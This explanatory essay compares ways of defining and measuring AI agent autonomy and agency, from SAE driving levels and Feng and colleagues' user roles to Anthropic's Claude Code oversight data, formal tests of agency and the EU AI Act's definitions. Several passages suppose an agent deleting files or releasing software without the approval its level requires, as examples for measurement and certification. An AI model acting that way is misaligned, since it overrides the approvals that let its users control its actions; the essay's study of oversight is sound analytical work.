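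These levels are ordered only by how much of the driving the system takes over. Each level gives the system everything the level below does and something more, so swapping the numbers 2 and 4 would lose information. SAE International, an engineering standards body, describes "a step-wise progression through the levels" but also calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal". In measurement theory, nominal numbers are only names, like the numbers on football shirts, and any renumbering would do just as well. SAE International explains "nominal" more narrowly, as meaning that a higher number doesn't indicate a better feature, more sophisticated technology or a later release.

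The order also hides a second dimension, the range of conditions in which the system can drive. SAE International acknowledges that this range is independent of the division of work, and that its levels merge the two for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 system that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. If we score the two dimensions separately, neither system ranks above the other on both. SAE International therefore asks people to state a feature's operating conditions along with its level, except at Levels 0 and 5, where no limits apply.

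Manufacturers assign the levels according to what the designers intended, because in SAE International's view no practical set of tests could establish a level conclusively. If the driver falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is on, the feature is still Level 3 and the driver is still the person who is supposed to take over. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking.

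### The case against levels

Two years before SAE International first issued its levels, a Defense Science Board task force advising the US military recommended giving up on levels of autonomy altogether. It had reviewed many studies of such levels, and its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), called them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

The Defense Science Board mainly objected to planners giving one level to a whole vehicle for a whole mission. An unmanned aircraft performs many functions at once, often at different levels, and the mixture changes from one phase of the mission to the next. It might follow a route by itself while a person aims its camera, and then land itself after the person has changed the plan. The Board thought that Sheridan's levels had been useful for describing a single moment, but that planners had misread them as a roadmap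 in which each level is harder to build than the last. It blamed this misreading for brittle designs that needed extra staff whenever something unexpected happened. It recommended that designers instead state what the person and the computer each do for every function and phase.

The complaint is supported by how many ways of dividing the work a ladder leaves out. If a system has four functions, and either a person or a computer can perform each, there are 16 possible combinations, but a ladder that adds one computer-run function at each step has only five rungs. This matters little for cars, because most of the missing combinations are useless, such as a system that can recover from a failure but can't steer. It matters more for aircraft, because one might navigate alone but need a person to aim its camera, and another might do the reverse, yet neither is more autonomous than the other.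 The Board also describes autonomy as a continuum, which is hard to reconcile with its own argument, because a continuum would rank these two aircraft.

### One coding agent at five levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define levels of autonomy by what the user does. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without its user, and they treat this as something developers can choose separately from the agent's capability. The user can be a person or another AI agent.

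Suppose a company has a coding agent that can edit files, run tests and release software. A user tells it that customers who refresh the payment page are paying twice. The table shows the agent at each of the five levels, with the same model, tools and request.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests code when the user asks for help | Plans the work and looks for the bug |
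| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share, such as writing tests | Edits the plan, does the rest, and can take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, but asks whether to block the second payment or refund it | Answers questions and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses a remedy and asks permission to release it | Says yes or no, and supplies missing passwords |
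| 5 | Observer | Fixes the bug and releases the new version without asking | Reads the logs, and can only switch the agent off |

The developer can change the level of autonomy without retraining the model, by changing when the agent stops and how the user can respond, so the level describes a deployment. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which for them is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

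The five roles are ordered by how much the user decides, not by how often the agent needs the user. An agent that asks permission before each of 50 commands treats its user as an approver, while one that asks two questions about what the customer wants treats its user as a consultant. The approver makes smaller decisions but has to be available almost constantly. No level fits an agent that never needs permission but lets the user interrupt, because users must approve some actions at Level 4 and can't give any input at Level 5.

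The level names can also mislead, because "consultant" and "collaborator" are roles for the user on Feng and colleagues' scale but roles for the AI on a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent present alongside it. At the consultant level, the agent therefore leads the work on Feng and colleagues' scale, while the person leads it on Morris and colleagues' scale.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to check an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is at Level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it doesn't, a user helps as an approver, then as a consultant, and so on until the agent passes. The level therefore depends on the pass mark. An agent that passes 85% of tasks alone and 95% with an approver is at Level 5 if the pass mark is 80%, but at Level 4 if the pass mark is 90%.

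A better model would also get a higher level in this test, even if the developer had given the user the same role. The test measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the definition concerns how much user involvement the developer has built in. The difference matters for the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool. To certify an agent, an inspector mainly needs to know whether it ever goes ahead without the consent its level requires.

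*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues give a reason not to rely on the level alone. A Level 4 agent that needs only one click from its user to do something dangerous may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent that does it unprompted.

### How people oversee Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use AI agents. It draws on sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The Claude Code data show whole sessions but come from a single product. The customer data cover thousands of deployments but show only isolated actions, such as running a command or sending a message. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the data and the researchers couldn't inspect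 them by hand.

The first measure was how long Claude Code runs before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat. Almost all percentiles below the 99th were fairly stable, so the rise came from a small number of unusually long runs.

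The other measures were how often users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval and how often they interrupted it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

If both trends measured a single quantity of autonomy, they would conflict, because more automatic approval suggests that the agent has more freedom and more interruptions suggest that it has less. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may be a by-product of how the work is set up. A user who approves every step can correct the agent at the next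 prompt without interrupting it. If experienced users also give the agent longer jobs, there is more time in each job for an interruption.

The figures also do not establish that experience changes users' behavior. The approval data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, and some users may take a while to change the setting.

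The agent's own behaviour also affects the results. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Among the customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

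The time between stops is a poor measure of autonomy by itself. If the same agent ran 2.5 times as fast, a 45-minute run would take 18 minutes, though the agent would make just as many decisions alone. Anthropic acknowledges this problem but still argues that people allow models less autonomy than they could handle, partly because METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile run in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The comparison gives little support to this conclusion, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent took. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide somewhat better evidence. Between August and December, their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though better models could explain both changes.

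Anthropic also had Claude rate the customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks that a system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. This illustrates why a regulator shouldn't use autonomy as a measure of risk. However, Claude had no fixed criteria for each number, and Anthropic recommends using the scores only for comparisons.

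Few other data of this kind exist. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026, to learn whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, which is part of a software vendor, combines Claude Code records with productivity measures from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It also relies on the length of uninterrupted work and the amount of human involvement. Its data are separate from Anthropic's, but the product and the main measures are the same, so agreement between the two would not show that the measures capture autonomy.

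### Agency as something people attribute

Some social scientists think better data would not help, because a system has no agency of its own to measure. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes machines, as they interact. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". In some languages, such as Samoan, grammar gives clues about whom a speaker regards as an agent, so anthropologists can observe the attribution directly. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

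Timaite and Castelle argue that attributing agency is closely tied to deciding who is responsible for an action. A company that describes its products as increasingly agentic may find it easier to blame those products when something goes wrong. Timaite and Castelle accept that some autonomy levels are partly about relationships, since they depend on how much control a person has. But they object to the idea that a system could one day have full autonomy as a property of its own.

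In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) take the opposite view, that agency consists of capacities in a system's internal organisation, such as representing its surroundings, pursuing goals and learning from mistakes. They compare a sponge larva with a grain of sand. Both may drift along the same path, but the larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle, whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

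Many such capacities appear only in the right circumstances, but researchers can still measure them. A tyre's grip depends on the road as well as the rubber, and engineers measure it by holding both constant. Researchers could similarly hold an agent's tools, permissions and task constant, add a simulated user who follows a script, and count how often the agent deletes a file without asking. Two laboratories that followed the same procedure should get similar results, even if they disagreed about whether the agent had agency.

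This reply works for specific tendencies, but it doesn't produce a general ranking. Suppose one agent asks before every deletion and another asks whenever its instructions are unclear. The first will stop more often when a user gives precise instructions to delete old files, and the second when a user gives vague instructions to write new ones. Which agent seems more autonomous depends on the user and the task, so researchers would have to test a range of both and justify their selection.

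The reply also doesn't settle who is accountable. Knowing how often an agent deletes files without asking doesn't determine whether its developer, its user or nobody should answer for the loss. Timaite and Castelle are therefore right to distrust unqualified claims that AI systems have more and more agency. Their argument is much weaker against a claim such as "with these settings, this agent released software without approval in four out of ten sessions".

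### What an autonomy level belongs to

Autonomy in use is a property of the model, scaffold, settings, user and task together. Anthropic similarly calls it "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

Narrower claims can apply to just one part of a system. A tendency to ask when instructions are unclear can be a property of the model, and testers can compare models on it by giving each the same scaffold and simulated users. The list of actions that need permission is part of the scaffold and its settings, and an inspector can check it without running the agent. This list is also the part that a developer can reasonably certify before release.

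But the list of permissions doesn't show whether anyone reads the requests. A designated approver who has approved 500 in a row without looking is close to an observer in practice, much like the sleeping driver of a Level 3 car. Developers could record how often users refuse or change a request, but a low rate might only mean that the agent rarely proposes anything wrong. So they would also need to insert a few harmless but clearly mistaken requests and count how many users catch them.

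## Minimum conditions for counting as an agent

Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels apply only to agents, so someone first has to decide which systems are agents. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes three minimum conditions. An agent's actions must change its surroundings in a meaningful, lasting and observable way (environmental impact). It must plan and carry out several steps towards an objective and adapt its goals to circumstances (goal-directed behaviour). It must also have a representation of its environment that it updates, uses in decisions and keeps between interactions (state awareness).

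Bent then rates each agent as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time, through memory), learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is only at the threshold for goal-directed behaviour, but intermediate for temporal coherence because it stores maps and its cleaning history. The proposal combines a category with a profile, since a system must meet a minimum standard to count as an agent and is then rated separately on each dimension.

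The first three dimensions are graded versions of the three entry conditions, so the minimum for agency is a set of cut-offs on those scales. Bent doesn't specify how long a change must last or how many steps a plan must have. The table applies the conditions to three systems.

| Condition | Thermostat | Plain chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact | Yes, though the room soon cools again | No, unless effects through its reader count | Yes, it edits files |
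| Goal-directed behaviour | No, it has a fixed target and no plan | No, it answers one message at a time | Yes, it plans, runs tests and revises its work |
| State awareness | Barely, it reads the current temperature | Only within a conversation, if at all | Within a session, and longer if it saves notes |

The thermostat and the chatbot fail and the coding agent passes, as most people would expect, but some of these results could easily change. Bent gives a smart-home system that maintains temperature settings and remembers recent preferences as an example of threshold temporal coherence, so a smart thermostat would fail only on goals. A coding agent that starts every session afresh could fail on state awareness, if "between interactions" means between sessions. Adding a notes file would then make it an agent. If the phrase means between messages, any chatbot that remembers the previous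 message meets the state awareness condition.

Bent also excludes static expert systems, which answer questions from fixed rules, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't a minimum condition, and Bent says the vacuum cleaner can't improve through experience either. Bent acknowledges that the field still needs measurable standards for the thresholds.

### Older definitions

The broadest well-known definition of an agent comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as covering "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because its thermometer is a sensor and its switch is an effector. So does a chatbot, if reading and writing text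 count as perceiving and acting. Russell and Norvig meant the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Bent attributes to the same textbook a longer list of conditions, including adapting to change and creating goals, that would exclude the thermostat.

In the same year, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. A weak agent operates autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds to its environment in good time and takes the initiative. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. A thermostat isn't even a weak agent, because it has no social ability and takes no initiative. A coding agent is one if choosing its own next step counts as initiative. Bent describes this as the first account of agenticness as a spectrum, but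 it has only three positions: no agency, weak agency and strong agency.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for agency in 2009. Individuality means the system is distinct from its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry means it is the source of its own actions and isn't merely moved by its surroundings. Normativity means goals or norms guide its behaviour. A bacterium meets all three conditions because it maintains its own membrane, powers its own swimming and can succeed or fail at staying alive.

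Whether a coding agent meets the third condition, normativity, depends on how we read that condition. Miehling and colleagues take normativity to involve generating one's own goals, which a coding agent doesn't do if its user supplies them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a system have goals that regulate what it does, and a coding agent has those.

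On the stricter reading, the bacterium is an agent and the coding agent isn't. Bent's conditions give the opposite result, because a bacterium doesn't make multi-step plans. The two definitions therefore aren't strict and lenient versions of the same category, and changing Bent's cut-offs alone wouldn't make them agree.

### Would the system adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) replace such lists with an experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

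In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and can go left or right. It reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that adapts, by learning of the change over repeated trials and going left instead of right, is an agent.

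Experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. Suppose they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it aims for. If it wants the cheese, it will start aiming for the side where cheese is less likely. If they then make cheese equally likely on both sides, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

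The test excludes objects that suit their situation only by luck. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They similarly count the training of a game-playing program as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose policy is frozen.

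Language models complicate this distinction because they can adapt without retraining. Suppose an engineer swaps two of a coding agent's commands, so that the one that ran its tests now deletes its log. An agent that reads the output may notice and use the other command, although its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. Its policy has changed if "policy" means the rule it follows at a given point in the session, but not if it means the fixed function from everything the agent has read to its next action.

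A system may also adapt to some changes but not to others. Miehling and colleagues turn the test into a graded account called functional agency. They rate how a system generates actions, models their outcomes and adapts when those outcomes change.

| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current reading | None | None |
| Language model | Uses context from the session | Correlations | Uses context |
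| Self-driving car | Uses an estimate of its state | Effects of its actions | Uses context |
| Robotic gripper | Uses an estimate of the object's position | Effects of its actions | Updates its parameters |
| Human | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | Can imagine what would have happened | Reflects on how to learn |

Each system dominates all those above it, so for these five systems functional agency is a scalar, although it has three components. Only the thermostat falls outside the category. But five hand-picked systems are weak evidence for a general ranking. The order also ranks a robotic gripper higher than a language model, which suggests that the three scales omit something many people care about, such as the range of goals a system can pursue. A language model with tools might rate higher than the one rated here, because it can try an action and observe the result.

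### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, need only a record of what a system did. They compare two explanations of it. The device explanation is a set of reactions, such as "turn right at a wall". The agent explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best step towards it. Each explanation gives the observed behaviour some probability. If the two are equally credible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

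probability of being an agent = agent probability ÷ (agent probability + device probability)

Suppose the observed moves had a probability of 2% under the agent explanation and 0.5% under the device explanation. If these were the only two explanations and were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent would be 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle could react only to its last move and the contents of the square in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ sets of rules. Treated as an agent, it could have any of four goals, one for each balloon.

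| The triangle's path | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Under 1% |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Under 1% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 8% |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Over 99% |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Over 99% |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | Over 99% if agents may change goals, under 1% if not |

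The last path shows how much the answer depends on what the observer assumes about agents. The method also allows only two explanations, so for the random path it assigns a 92% probability to the triangle being a device, even though neither explanation fits well.

These probabilities measure the strength of the evidence, not how agentic the system is. Suppose every ten steps made the agent explanation ten times more probable relative to the device explanation. The probability of being an agent would be 91% after ten steps and 99% after twenty, even though the system had not changed. Ranking systems by this probability would partly rank them by how long someone had observed them.

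The two tests can give different results. AlphaGo's policy network picks a move from the board position without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues think it makes sense to explain it as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of all its weights. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count such a frozen policy as an agent unless its training was included. The thermostat also fails their test, but Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge", because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe.

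Kenton and colleagues object that past behaviour can't show whether a system has a goal or only happened to act as if it did. A robot that had memorised the route to the magenta balloon would look like an agent until someone moved the balloon. They also point out that the method has little evidence to use when a system makes only one or two simple choices. Xu and Rivera add that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

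A less obvious difficulty is that the method works partly because the devices are so simple. If any computer program could count as a device, so could a program that takes a goal and plans how to reach it. As Orseau and colleagues acknowledge, describing an agent as a device would then require at most a fixed amount of extra complexity, however long the behaviour continued. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, because there are usually many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

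### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues argue that every such test needs a frame of reference, a set of choices that the system doesn't determine. They start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions, treat adaptation as a separate fourth, and argue that each one requires such a choice.

The observer first has to decide where the system's boundary lies, such as whether a thermostat includes its heater. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Deciding whether it has a goal requires a rule for excluding trivial goals, because otherwise a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of doing so. Finally, the observer has to choose which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A system that follows a fixed rule from input to output is adaptive if any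 change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their test depends on the choice of variables. Their example is a program with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of the program contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single agent, and they consider both accurate. Even the number of agents therefore depends on the choice of variables. The question of how many agents there are also arises for a coding product in which one copy of a model assigns work to five others.

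The argument affects all three views of agency. If agency is a category, two inspectors may disagree about whether a system is an agent because they chose different frames, even if neither has made a mistake. If it is a profile, a model's efficacy depends on whether the boundary includes its tools. If it is a scalar, changing the frame could reverse a ranking. Suppose one coding product has the better model and another has a scaffold that retries failed steps. The first might rank higher if the boundary surrounds only the model, and the second if it surrounds the whole product.

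Abel and colleagues make a good philosophical case that agency depends on a frame, though they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. But they go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. An inspector who wants to know what a product could do to its customers has a reason to choose a frame that includes the product's tools and permissions. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers could choose the frames that best predict or explain behaviour.

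Some comparisons may also hold in every reasonable frame. A rule loose enough to attribute to a rock the goal of rolling downhill would surely attribute goals to a coding agent too, and making the rule stricter would exclude the rock before the coding agent. Researchers could look for comparisons that hold across frames, much as dominance identifies rankings that hold across different weights.

### The AI Agent Index as a working category

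The latest AI Agent Index, which covers the period up to the end of 2025, shows how researchers can set workable criteria for agents without settling these disputes. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and included 30: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Each system had to meet four criteria for agency (autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality), as well as criteria for impact and practicality.

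A system meets the impact criterion if it attracts at least 10,000 searches (or 20,000 stars on GitHub, for open-source projects), if its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or if its developer belongs to certain industry or safety initiatives. To meet the practicality criterion, it must be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. An obscure start-up's product could be just as agentic as ChatGPT Agent and still be left out. Staufer and colleagues call GitHub Copilot an agent but exclude it because it only writes code, while they include Claude Code because it can do general work by writing code. The Index lists agents worth documenting, so a system's exclusion doesn't mean it isn't an agent.

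The autonomy test is less precise than it looks because it equates two different standards. Staufer and colleagues require a system to do most tasks alone while relying on a person for critical decisions, which is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's Level 3. They treat this as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' Level 2, where the user and the agent plan and work together. An agent that did half the work and left the rest to its user would meet Feng and colleagues' standard but not Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

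The size of the category also depends on its purpose. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the first edition listed 67 systems, and its final step let the researchers include others at their discretion. The new edition listed fewer than half as many, even though companies were releasing agents faster, because it covered each system in more depth.

### Evidence for a natural category

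A gap in the distribution of systems would be one sign that agents form a natural category, and not just one drawn for a purpose. Researchers could score several hundred varied systems on planning, persistence and recovery from errors, and see whether most scored either high or low. The sample would have to include systems that nobody calls agents, so the Index's 30 systems wouldn't be suitable. Finding no gap wouldn't rule out a category, because two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves of the same width produce a single hump if their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart.

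A distinct mechanism would be better evidence that agency is a category. An obvious candidate is the loop that sends the result of each action back to the model, since the same model can be a chatbot without the loop and a coding agent with it. But the loop adds very little if it runs once and a lot if it runs a thousand times. The Index requires at least three tool calls, a cutoff that people chose on this scale.

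The strongest evidence for a real boundary between agents and other systems would be several properties appearing together, as they do when water freezes. Engineers could add tools, memory and a loop to a chatbot one at a time, in different orders, and measure abilities they hadn't directly built in. If planning, persistence and error recovery all jumped at the same step, whatever the order, that step would look like a real boundary. If each rose gradually or at a different step, agency would look more like a profile.

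Paul Meehl developed taxometric methods to detect categories even when the scores show no visible gap. One of them, MAXCOV, needs at least three indicators. Researchers divide the cases into bands by their scores on one indicator, such as persistence. Within each band, they calculate the covariance of two others, such as planning and error recovery, to measure how far those scores rise and fall together.

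Suppose there are two hidden groups, agents and non-agents, and the indicators are unrelated within each group. In a band that contains only agents, planning and error recovery will then be unrelated. In a mixed band they will rise together, because the agents score higher on both. If a fraction *p* of the band are agents,

covariance = *p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in average planning) × (difference in average error recovery)

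If agents score 4 points higher than non-agents on each of two measures, the covariance between the measures is 0.76 in a band with 5% or 95% agents and 4 in a band with 50%. If covariance peaks in the middle bands, that suggests two groups, while a single underlying dimension typically gives a flatter curve. Lopsided scores can distort the curve, so researchers compare it with simulated data of both kinds and check whether other taxometric methods give the same result.

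It isn't clear whether anyone has applied such a test to AI systems. Bent assesses example systems qualitatively, and Wissuchek and Zschech sort systems by a cut-off. They rate each system from 0 to 3 on four dimensions of cognitive agency and four of environmental agency, and treat a total of 6 or more on either set as high. On ratings from February 2025, OpenAI's Operator is a "complex agent", with 8 for cognitive agency and 6 for environmental agency. Microsoft's Copilot Agents, with 5 and 6, are "task agents". If the cut-off were 7, Operator would be a "research agent" and Copilot Agents would be "simple agents". A cut-off can sort systems whether or not they form natural groups.

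A taxometric test of AI systems would also face a problem that is less severe with people. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Products built on the same model tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so their scores could be related within each group, which would break the method's main assumption. A peak might only separate products with strong models from those with weak ones. To avoid this, researchers could test systems that all use the same model and differ only in their scaffolds. Even a clear result might not last, because developers could later build systems that fall between the groups.

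## Legal definitions of autonomous AI systems

Legislators have to decide what a law covers before anyone knows whether agents form a natural category, because a law either applies to a system or doesn't. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates "AI systems" and doesn't use any of the scholarly definitions of an agent. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), into seven elements.

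| Element of Article 3(1) | How the Commission reads it | What it excludes in practice |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Any hardware and software, including quantum computers | Almost nothing |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Learning while in use, which is optional | Nothing |
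| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers encoded, or that one can deduce from behaviour | Very little |
| "infers" how to generate outputs | Developers used machine learning, or logic applied to encoded knowledge | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Most things a program might produce | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Effects on objects, data or other software | Purely passive systems |

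The Act sets a low threshold for autonomy, although its phrase "varying levels of autonomy" suggests a scale. According to the Commission, a system meets the threshold if it has some reasonable degree of independence. Even a system that needs a person to type in every input qualifies, as long as nobody specifies the exact output. A chatbot that waits for each question therefore qualifies, as does an agent that works overnight.

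In effect, the rule requires autonomy above zero. The word "reasonable" suggests a slightly higher threshold, but the Commission doesn't specify it. "Varying" is also ambiguous. The Commission sensibly takes it to mean that some systems may be more autonomous than others. Read literally, it could require each system to operate at more than one level of autonomy, which would exclude a system that always operates without human involvement.

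The Act requires autonomy, but this excludes almost no system that meets the inference condition. A thermostat that runs for years untouched has considerable autonomy in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside the Act because people wrote its rule. Adaptiveness excludes nothing, because the Act says only that a system "may" have it. Kenton and colleagues made adaptation the test of whether something is an agent, whereas under the Act a system can qualify as an AI system whether its weights are frozen or it learns every day.

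### Where inference begins

Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends mostly on what counts as inference, and the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission lists search methods and expert systems among the AI techniques that enable inference. Yet it excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules, because they don't learn from data. The expert systems it includes don't learn from data either.

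The Commission also leaves out programs that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. On a literal reading, a large neural network that forecast a shop's sales no better than the average would be outside the Act until its developers made it more accurate. Many years of established use is another sign that a system falls outside, so a technique that is covered now might not be covered later.

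Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”* calls the definition opaque and argues that the guidelines make it even less clear. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) recommends the guidelines to companies as a useful tool, though they aren't binding. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and rules out an exhaustive list of AI systems. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Two inspectors could therefore disagree about whether the same forecasting program is an AI system, which is a weakness in a definition written for a legal purpose.

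The weakness has limited effect because few duties follow from being an AI system. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The heavier duties depend on how a system is used. A program that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers is normally high-risk, whatever its degree of autonomy, while an agent that tidies a company's code normally isn't. The degree of autonomy matters only once a system is classed as high-risk, because Article 14 then requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act provides no scale for this, so providers have to judge how much oversight is enough.

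### A compute figure backed by a profile

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models inside most agents. The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

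Since no agreed scale of capability exists, Article 51 uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore pass the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

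A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These cover the number of parameters, training data, compute, kinds of input and output, evaluation results, reach among businesses and number of registered users. The evaluation criterion includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to".

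Annex XIII is in effect a profile. It lists criteria without weighting them, and its only cut-off is that a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 business users in the EU have access to it. If the Commission designated one model, it could hardly leave out another that scored at least as high on every criterion. But if the other model had better tools and far fewer users, the Annex wouldn't settle the question and officials would have to use their judgement.

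The Annex also mixes properties of a model, such as its parameters and training compute, with access to tools, which usually belongs to the product built around the model. A developer can publish a model without tools, and another company can later connect it to a command line and a payment account. Officials who assess only the model could therefore underestimate what the product can do.

Training compute is easy to measure, and on a ratio scale. However, it measures the effort put into training, and a regulator can use it to gauge risk only if more compute brings more capability and more capability brings more danger. It has almost nothing to do with autonomy in use, because a model's training compute is the same whether a person must approve every command or the model runs unsupervised.

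Developers can also improve a model without increasing its counted compute. A recital in the Act addresses part of this problem by including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. But compute used after deployment doesn't count, so a developer could improve a smaller model's answers by letting it reason for longer. Better training methods also produce the same capability with fewer operations. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

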